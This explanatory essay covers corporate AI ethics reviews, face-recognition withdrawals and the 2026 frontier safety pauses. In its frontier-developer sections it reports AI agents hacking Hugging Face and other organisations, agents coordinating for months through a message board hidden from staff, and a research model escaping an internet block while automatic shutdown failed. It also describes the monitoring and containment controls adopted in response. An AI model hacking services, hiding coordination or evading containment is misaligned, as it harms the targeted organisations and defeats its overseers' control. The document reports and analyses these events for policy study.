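Suppose a company considers 200 AI proposals. It drops 30 before launch, six of them for ethical reasons, and later withdraws five products after complaints that they did harm. An incident database would include only those last five, so all abandoned projects would seem to have been abandoned for ethical reasons, when the true share is 11 out of 35, or 31%. The review process would also look useless because the database would omit the six proposals that reviewers stopped.

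Publicity, by contrast, exaggerates the reviewers' power if the company tells a journalist about the six refusals but not about 20 objections that executives overruled. Refusing a product also costs the company little if it was unlikely to sell. To judge a programme, outsiders would need to know how many proposals its reviewers examined, how many they refused, and how often someone overruled them. Microsoft's published count of its Sensitive Uses reviews gives only the first number.

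### Face recognition for the police

Withdrawals of products already on sale are easier to trace, and the largest involve face recognition. According to Privacy SOS, a coalition of 70 civil-rights and community groups asked Amazon in 2018 to stop selling its Rekognition software to the police, as did some shareholders and later some employees. Amazon kept selling it.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM dropped general-purpose face recognition, Microsoft held off selling it to the police pending regulation, and Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use (AI Business, 2021). The case against the technology had changed little since 2018, but the protests had made selling it far more embarrassing. These decisions are therefore better evidence for the power of outside pressure than of ethics reviews.

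Amazon hoped its one-year moratorium would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 the company extended the moratorium indefinitely. The service terms of its cloud division, AWS, still contained it in May 2026, but in a narrow form. Police departments may not use Rekognition to compare faces "in connection with criminal investigations", though they may use it to look for missing people. Another clause sets conditions for law-enforcement agencies that do use face comparison in criminal investigations, which implies that the moratorium doesn't cover all of them.

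The narrow wording may not have been part of the original promise. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms and found that the words about criminal investigations first appeared on 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement. In January 2024 a government inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition to search images and videos. Amazon replied that the software has many functions besides comparing faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach. The FBI would not comment on which functions it used. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee has also sued Amazon in Britain, alleging that it sold Rekognition to British police, and that Amazon maintains it has kept its word.

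Microsoft has required new customers to apply for access to its face-recognition services since June 2022. In May 2024 it banned the use of its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition "by or for" American police departments, according to Quartz. It also forbids police anywhere in the world to use that service to identify people in real time through mobile cameras. IBM's withdrawal was not complete. In 2023 The Verge reported that the company had signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics platform that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its promise, which concerned general-purpose products.

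Other suppliers were ready to serve the police. Joseph Pisani reported in 2021 that most American police departments bought their face recognition from lesser-known firms, and Guariglia (2025) describes continuing harm in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*. The withdrawals may have kept the technology out of some departments that would have bought it from a familiar brand, but for the rest they mainly affected which company made the sale. The local bans that followed the campaigns could bind every supplier, but only within a city or state. A national rule remains a proposal. In September 2026, Kimery reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* on a bill that would require explicit permission from Congress before federal agencies used such systems.

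### Emotion inference, weapons and surveillance

Microsoft's decision to stop selling emotion recognition looks more like the result of an ethics programme. In June 2022 the company revised its Responsible AI Standard. To comply, it removed what its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* calls "AI classifiers of sensitive attributes", including features that guessed a person's emotional state, gender or age from a photograph. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said one reason was that scientists do not agree on what emotions are or how to infer them from faces.

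Raji and colleagues recommend this kind of objection, since more accurate labels cannot fix a system with nothing sound to predict. Existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Microsoft stopped selling emotion inference generally but still allowed it in Seeing AI, its app that describes people and surroundings to blind users. Amazon's Rekognition continued to offer guesses about emotion. Restricting all suppliers at once required legislation, the EU's AI Act, and that restriction covers only use at work and in education.

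Google's pledge on weapons began with a staff protest. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's software to help analyse drone footage. The company decided not to renew the contract. That June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas. Maven continued without Google, and the data-analysis company Palantir became one of the project's main contractors.

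In February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security. Under the new principles, Google commits to pursuing projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh their foreseeable risks, with human oversight and respect for international law.

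The old list ruled out some uses regardless of safeguards. Under the new principles, reviewers have to weigh each case, and a weapon with good enough safeguards could pass. Google therefore turned the decision about which uses to pursue back into a problem of harm reduction. The pledge lasted almost seven years, longer than many corporate policies, and may have prevented contracts that nobody outside the company heard about. But Google could repeal it without asking the employees whose protest had led to it.

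### What ethics staff can do

Interviews with employees help explain why ethical objections seldom stop a product without support from elsewhere. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launches, and to show the value of their work in companies that reward measurable results. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on. Raising a problem often put their careers at some risk.

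Engineers also have difficulty getting ethical concerns resolved. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and other practitioners and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from small bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even those in fairly powerful positions often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their jobs or because the company's incentives worked against them. Objecting to a product is usually more contentious than reporting a bug, because it means asking colleagues to give up the work their budgets and promotions depend on.

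The best-known conflict was over a research paper on the risks of large language models, not a product review. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, recounts how Google hired Gebru, who had warned that AI could spread racism, then forced her out in late 2020. Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation.

Companies have since closed or reorganized several ethics teams. Twitter cut its algorithm ethics group in November 2022. In March 2023, Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. Early in 2024, according to Wired, Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, whose founder had told Reuters about the company's refusals three years earlier.

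Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI after the layoffs, and its large number of Sensitive Uses reviews in 2026 shows that the review process continued. But a central office usually sees a product when a team submits it for approval. The ethics and society team had worked with designers while they were still deciding what to make, when plans are easiest to change.

### Choosing between ideas before anyone builds them

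*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, at this early stage, a team compare how well a model would have to perform with how well it could realistically perform. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, because the listener can guess the garbled words, but not for the transcript of a trial. The researchers used 774 examples of AI, including 261 cases of harm, to draw seven charts of risk factors, which they then applied to six case studies. Their method should help to catch products that cannot work well enough, such as a tool meant to predict job performance from facial movements. It would help less with an accurate surveillance system, which has no such mismatch.

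*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Washington toolkit with 24 cards about human values and the harms that can threaten them. Thirty designers who watched a demonstration rated the toolkit's usefulness at 6.5 out of 7, but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.6. Most were reluctant to leave their usual design software for a separate website, so the researchers moved the cards into that software.

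Twelve designers then used the new version for about 45 minutes each. One had sketched a feature that would detect a student's stress and automatically suggest a break. After placing a card about autonomy next to one about support for creativity, the designer realised that the feature took a choice away from the student, and reworked the whole concept. Participants often revised or removed intrusive features in this way. Those who looked at cards about harm in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.3 major revisions, compared with 1.8 for those who looked at them later. But the researchers had not assigned people to look early or late, so the more reflective designers may simply have picked up the cards sooner. The exercise also required everyone to come up with "an AI-enabled solution", so designers could not conclude that students needed something other than AI, however much they changed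 their ideas.

In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave 15 professionals with experience of developing AI a real chance to reject product ideas. The participants were divided into four teams and asked to act as colleagues at a fictional education company. Each person rated six ideas on 15 questions about demand, feasibility, cost and harm. The teams then discussed the ratings and placed each idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

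All four teams rated the same two ideas high-risk and low-benefit. One would have graded teachers using classroom cameras, test scores and student evaluations. The other would have monitored pupils' faces and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The teams thought school administrators might benefit from the teacher-grading system, but gave more weight to the harm to teachers, who would not buy or use it. They also doubted that anyone could measure good teaching from such data. Ethical and technical objections reinforced each other, as they had in the abandoned projects that Chappidi and Singh studied.

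The agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers had included ideas they expected to be risky, some inspired by the AIAAIC database, and nobody's salary depended on the result. The study also had no comparison group, so the teams might have rejected the same two ideas without the questions and the chart.

A more serious obstacle, according to interviews after the workshops, was that most of the 15 participants had no say in which new products their employers made and worked only on improving existing ones. The few who did have a say reported that board members or investors often overrode the final decision in favour of ambitious, risky ideas that followed the market. Better tools can help a team recognise a product it should not build, but in these companies the team usually did not make that decision.

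## What frontier developers did when safeguards fell behind

Frontier safety frameworks were supposed to spare safety staff the argument that ethics staff usually lose. Before any launch was at stake, the company would write down what would make it stop. Such a promise is easy to keep until stopping becomes expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before that happened. OpenAI acted on a similar promise that August, then announced eleven days later that it was rewriting the document containing it. Yet both companies slowed some of their work again before the end of the year, so the written promises explain only part of what happened.

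### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered levels. Level 3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined, because models that would need them were several generations away. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if a model's abilities required stronger safeguards than those in place.

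Anthropic suspected from the start that it could not meet the highest levels alone. It hoped that by the time its models needed protection from misuse by foreign states, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help.

Anthropic switched on its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, although it had not established through testing whether the models needed them. The company counts this as a success because it found the Level 3 standard workable at a reasonable cost. It also lists better filters, and the frameworks and laws elsewhere that its safety policy encouraged, but it doesn't list any model that the policy delayed.

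Higher levels could have meant a long delay. To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. The report describes its top standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A company that had promised not to train without such security would have had to stop training until it became possible.

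Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, so the company could rarely show that a model had crossed one. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

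Ambiguity is the weakest of these reasons for dropping a promise to pause. In 2025 Anthropic had responded to an ambiguous result by assuming the worst, and it could have gone on doing so. Ambiguity mattered because it left Anthropic with little evidence to persuade others to pause, so it was more likely to have to pause alone. The case for the change therefore depends mainly on what competitors would do. If a lone pause only lets less careful companies take the lead, promising one makes little sense. But a company that reasons this way will keep its commitments only while they require little sacrifice, as critics of voluntary frameworks had predicted.

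Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining Levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It says it decided against this because it would have undermined the policy's intent. The decision deserves some credit, since outsiders would have found loose definitions harder to spot than an open reversal.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts review in some circumstances. If a new model needed security that Anthropic couldn't provide, the company would describe the gap in its next risk report and could continue training, whereas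 the 2023 policy would have stopped training until the security was in place.

GovAI worried that rivals would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but the next company to reach a threshold with demanding requirements slowed down.

### OpenAI's August halt

Immediately after its agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

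On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. An article posted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, links this level to defeating sophisticated defences without instructions on how to do it. OpenAI's published safety rules for frontier models, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards for such a model even during development, so the company slowed work on Astra until it had them.

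On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that work on customer products and some other research continued.

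Jobs had to meet new conditions before they could resume. Any program running code written by a model needed stronger isolation, and more than one barrier had to separate riskier work from the internet. Automated monitoring had to cover all training and testing that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. If a monitor raised a serious alarm and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the run. Before July, OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Its staff later told a security conference that the agents had been cooperating for months through a message board nobody at the company knew about.

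The Astra decision is the clearest case so far of a framework affecting the pace of development. OpenAI faced much the same uncertainty that Anthropic had described in February. It could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it treated that as sufficient reason to slow down. So a threshold can work even when the tests are inconclusive, provided the company must act unless it can rule out the danger.

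It is harder to judge how much the rule burdened OpenAI. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the tighter security, but gave no figure. By 11 September it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was therefore selling the model at most five weeks after saying that it could not rule out a critical danger.

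The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, work that took 100 units of computing now takes 120, so the company can do about 17% less of it. Over a year, that equals nearly nine weeks of lost monitored work, compared with two weeks for the pause. The estimate varies by task, and chips are not the only limit on research. Still, ordinary safeguards can slow development even when nobody describes them as a slowdown.

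Forlini describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It had some precedent, since Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, had already praised the company for suspending its internal use of a model while it built new safeguards. The August pause may have been the last use of the rule in its old form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework just as its models approached the critical thresholds. The company says it needs a broader approach, and the controls it added in August are stricter than the old ones. But Anthropic also rewrote its policy as it approached the more demanding safety levels, and a rule that a company can revise at that point offers the public limited protection.

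### Four leaders agree to slow down

By September, former researchers had issued warnings that spread widely online, and some employees had resigned. At a staff meeting, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. He had written in August that the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

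On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the July incident but more capable could take control of computers across the whole internet. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once and said the second would need the rest of the industry.

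*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how others responded within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

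The agreement was remarkable, given how bitterly these companies compete. But it amounted to little as a slowdown, because none of the three replies included a date, a length or a threshold. Berkowitz noted at the time that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

### OpenAI's second halt

Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI research model bypassed a block on internet access and asked an outside chatbot for help with a question. The new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The procedure announced in August had allowed staff 30 minutes to clear an alarm or pause the run.

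OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. It said it would resume after validating its repairs and attacking its own defences again. It abandoned the run involving the model that had escaped and planned a new run with more alignment training.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI halted training. Its incident report links the halt to the escape on 20 September. The Associated Press story that KQED ran as *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* emphasises that the company announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Both accounts could be true if the escape caused the halt and the other disclosures made it harder to keep secret.

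OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then it had tightened security and barred its training systems from the internet. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company did not announce the restart until 23 October. OpenAI had said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared.

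### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei revealed in a second essay that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of text. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision.

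Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

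Such a limit could matter more over time. If each model takes twelve weeks to help produce its successor, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle to fourteen weeks and slows progress by about a seventh. If AI later shortens the cycle to two weeks, the same wait doubles it to four and halves the speed. The company could not complete more than 26 cycles a year, however good the models became. This assumes that work stops during the wait. If researchers can use the previous model almost as effectively, the wait slows them only a little.

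On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Lotz, the limits would change over time and come with shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models.

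### What caused the slowdowns

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning; much work on Astra | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Pre-training of the next model |
| Length | Two weeks for models meant for release; longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Had an incident just happened? | Yes | Yes | No, according to Amodei |
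| Did a published rule require it? | Yes for Astra | OpenAI linked it to the incident, not to a rule | No, the company had recently raised its standard |
| Condition for resuming | Isolation, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour | Validated repairs and further attacks on its own defences | Better security and alignment |

Incidents are the most likely cause of OpenAI's two halts. OpenAI imposed the first restrictions immediately after the Hugging Face attack, before it had reached its conclusion about Astra. Its executives told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its announcement the company listed the attack first among the developments that made the safeguards urgent.

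The framework probably had some effect of its own in August, because it gave OpenAI a reason to restrict Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have restricted the model without the rule. Any sensible executive might hesitate over a model with exceptional hacking skills a few weeks after a less capable one had hacked five services. But the rule made hesitation the default, so anyone who wanted to proceed had to explain why.

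Staff and politicians seem to have influenced what companies said more than when they stopped work. After the July attack, prominent safety experts signed a public letter calling for coordinated pacing, and OpenAI called its August pause "pacing". In September, with midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. This explanation fits the timing of the September statements, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had already stopped some work in July.

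Anthropic's delay is hard to explain. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so a written commitment was evidently not necessary for a delay. Incidents played some part. Anthropic had found that its own agents had hacked three organisations, and Amodei had urged every developer to act as if the July attack had happened to it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggests that slowing down also became less risky as Chinese companies fell behind, because American companies had made it harder for them to copy American models by training on the models' answers. If that was the cause, the delay depended on a comfortable lead and might not be repeated in a closer race.

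Restraint that comes mainly after accidents protects people only if early accidents are mild enough to learn from, as the July attack was. Frameworks were meant to make companies stop before the damage, but the restrictions on Astra are the only clear example here of a published threshold doing so.

### How long the delays were

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 about eleven weeks later in August, and Opus 4.5 about sixteen weeks after that in November. A six-week delay is just over half of the first gap and more than a third of the second. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks later, and GPT-5.2 four weeks after that. Its two halts in 2026, of two weeks and 11 days, were each shorter than either gap.

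These comparisons probably make the delays look more significant than they were. A company can build several releases on one pre-trained model, so the gap between pre-training runs is longer than the gap between products. Staff can also work on something else during a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replies that if the company used the announcement to hide that it was still racing, an insider would probably expose it.

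Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, Anthropic has risked half its lead. But the delay looks much smaller next to the time needed to make AI safe. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. Even one year is almost nine times as long as Anthropic's delay.

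The longer delay would be hard to achieve by his own figures. He thinks democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian ones, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Using the whole lead would provide at most one year of the one or two he wants. Export controls might lengthen the lead, and an agreement with China would make it matter less. Without either, a slowdown by American companies alone would fall short of what he says would make the biggest difference.

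### Slower on the same course

In his September essay, Amodei conceded a good deal to critics of harm reduction. He no longer thought it was enough to invest in preventing risks, because prevention could not keep up with growing capabilities, so he wanted developers to control the pace as well. The concession is significant because few people have more reason to believe that safeguards can be added along the way.

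Unlike many of those critics, Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise to pause no longer includes a threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell what evidence would count. Karnofsky has also described how much pressure staff felt to find that their models were not too dangerous.

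The two statements are consistent if pacing means developing the same technology more slowly. Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. They concern how carefully and how fast companies build frontier AI. A developer could satisfy all five without showing that society needed its next model, or that a narrower tool would not serve people better. Nor would they require a company selling video software that scores job applicants' faces to justify its product.

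A few of the proposals touch on the direction of AI development. A speed limit strict enough to prevent full recursive self-improvement would rule out one way of building AI while it lasted. The ceiling that Altman and Brockman suggest could go further, since it concerns how powerful AI should become as well as when. But they want the limit to evolve and to be relative to what people can do. If people with AI tools counted as more capable each year, the ceiling would rise too and become another form of pacing. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, by contrast, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it.

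Pacing could also help indirectly with scope. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down gives it more time to deliberate. His argument is sound, but six weeks is little time for a legislature to hold hearings, let alone decide which uses of AI to allow. The company will also have spent those weeks preparing to train its next model.

### Whether the companies are serving themselves

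David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, warned on the day of the September statements that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, or an election stunt. The public support for slowing down has also helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

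The suspicion has some basis. Large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect their position. A slowdown can also coincide with a commercial need. Siddiqui notes that in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers. This makes the halts weaker evidence of sacrifice, though it doesn't show that a shortage caused either one.

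Some of what Amodei asks for is hard to explain as regulatory capture. He opposes a federal law that would stop American states from passing stronger ones, and he thinks companies that comply with AI laws should still be liable when their carelessness causes harm. A company seeking convenient rules would usually want a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points. Another of his defenders, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, says Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

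Mowshowitz's own objection applies even if Anthropic is acting in good faith. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, and sometimes doesn't. But he argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and that this draws its rivals into both races. He also considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate. On his view, a sincere company can speed up development as much as a cynical one. Amodei would answer that Anthropic's rivals are racing anyway, and that a leading company's example has more influence.

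Since Sacks issued his challenge, OpenAI has stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and Anthropic has delayed a new one for at least six weeks, though no law required either to do so. That is more than he predicted companies engaged in a stunt would do. But OpenAI's pause followed a containment failure, and Anthropic, which benefits from appearing careful, is the main source of information about its own delay.

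## Whether safer systems lead to faster development

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models in October 2026, once it had repaired its safeguards, so the repairs that made the work safer also allowed it to continue. Similarly, drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, which economists call risk compensation. If AI companies respond to better safeguards by building faster, harm reduction speeds up development without questioning its course, and people could end up no safer than before.

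### An illustrative model of pace and harm

A small model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A developer chooses its pace, v, and gains Bv, where B is what each unit of pace earns. Its systems cause harm of

H = av²/k

where a is the danger of the technology and k is the quality of the safeguards. Harm grows with the square of pace because a hurried developer releases more systems and also checks each one less. The developer bears only a share s of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and everyone else bears the rest.

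The developer wants the largest possible value of Bv − sav²/k. It speeds up until the next unit of pace would add more to its own losses than to its gains, which happens at B = 2sav/k. Solving for v gives the pace it prefers, and putting that pace into the formula for harm gives the damage that follows:

v* = Bk/(2sa)

H* = B²k/(4s²a)

The developer's preferred pace and the total harm both rise in proportion to k, the quality of the safeguards. Doubling k halves the harm at any given pace, but it also doubles the pace the developer prefers. Doubling the pace multiplies harm by four, so the combined effect is to double total harm. The table uses B = 2 and a = 1.

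| Case | Pace | Harm | Developer's gain minus all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards (k = 1), developer bears a quarter of the harm | 4 | 16 | −8 |
| Better safeguards (k = 2), developer free to speed up | 8 | 32 | −16 |
| Better safeguards, pace held at 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Better safeguards, developer bears half of the harm | 4 | 8 | 0 |

In the last row, a liability law makes the developer pay for more of the damage, so the developer chooses the old pace even though no rule limits how fast it can go.

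If the developer's gain equals the whole benefit to society, benefits net of harm come to B²k(2s − 1)/(4s²a). Better safeguards (a higher k) increase this only if the developer bears more than half of the harm (s > 1/2). If it bears less than half, it develops so fast that it does more harm than good, and better safeguards increase both, so the net harm grows. If customers gain more than they pay for, the share of harm the developer must bear for better safeguards to help is lower than one half.

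The result also depends on each unit of pace being worth as much as the last. If the gain is B ln v instead, each increase in pace adds less than the one before, and harm stays at B/(2s) however good the safeguards are. Harm reduction works best when something else limits the pace. Suppose a chip shortage caps the pace at 5. As k rises from 1 to 1.25, the developer speeds up from 4 to 5 and harm rises from 16 to 20. Beyond that, the developer can't go faster, so harm falls, reaching 12.5 when k is 2.

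### A single cautious company

The economist Philip Trammell reaches a starker result in *Notes on risk compensation*. He imagines one lab whose AI either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where C is the system's capability and S is the amount of safety work. If there is no catastrophe, each unit of capability is worth 1 to the lab.

Suppose the lab also values life without AI at 1. When S is 1, any system would be too dangerous to be worth deploying, so the lab builds nothing and survival is certain. When S is 2, it builds a system with a capability of 1, and the chance of survival drops to 61%. When S is 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance drops to 47%. More safety work lowers the chance of survival further, towards 37%.

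Aviation makes this less paradoxical. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Yet later safety work made flying much safer, because passengers gain little from a recklessly flown plane. Safety work also helps in Trammell's model if capability has a ceiling. With a ceiling of 3, raising S from 4 to 10 increases the chance of survival from 47% to 74%.

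A well-known 1975 study found that American motorists largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence for the effect is stronger in professional stock-car racing, where a little more speed greatly improves a driver's chance of winning. Competing AI companies look more like racing drivers than commuters, though that is only an analogy. Trammell thinks riskier behavior usually offsets only part of a safety improvement, and takes no firm view on AI.

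A reader of Trammell's essay objected that danger was not slowing AI companies down much, and that a company already moving as fast as it can can't speed up in response to a safeguard. Trammell agreed that this was mostly true but thought it could well change. The pauses of 2026 suggest that it has begun to change, since a company that slows down because its safeguards are weak can speed up again when they improve.

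### Races between several developers

A company that gives up speed may lose to a competitor that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. A winner with a precaution level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At full enmity, a team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

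Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when capability varies between 0 and 1.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity, precautions cost half as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |

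The bottom row matters most for harm reduction. The original model has no separate term for how much precautions slow a team down, but halving that slowdown is mathematically the same as doubling the range of capability, which always lowers the risk. A team gains little by skipping precautions that hardly slow it down.

Robert Trager and four colleagues are less optimistic. In their model, described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system and a larger reward if it avoids disaster. When researchers discover a cheap way to make AI safer, companies can use it to lower their risk, or keep their old level of risk and build something more capable. Competition pushes them towards the second choice and can eliminate the whole benefit of the discovery. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner's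 prize does not depend on how capable its AI is, so companies gain less by trading the extra safety for capability.

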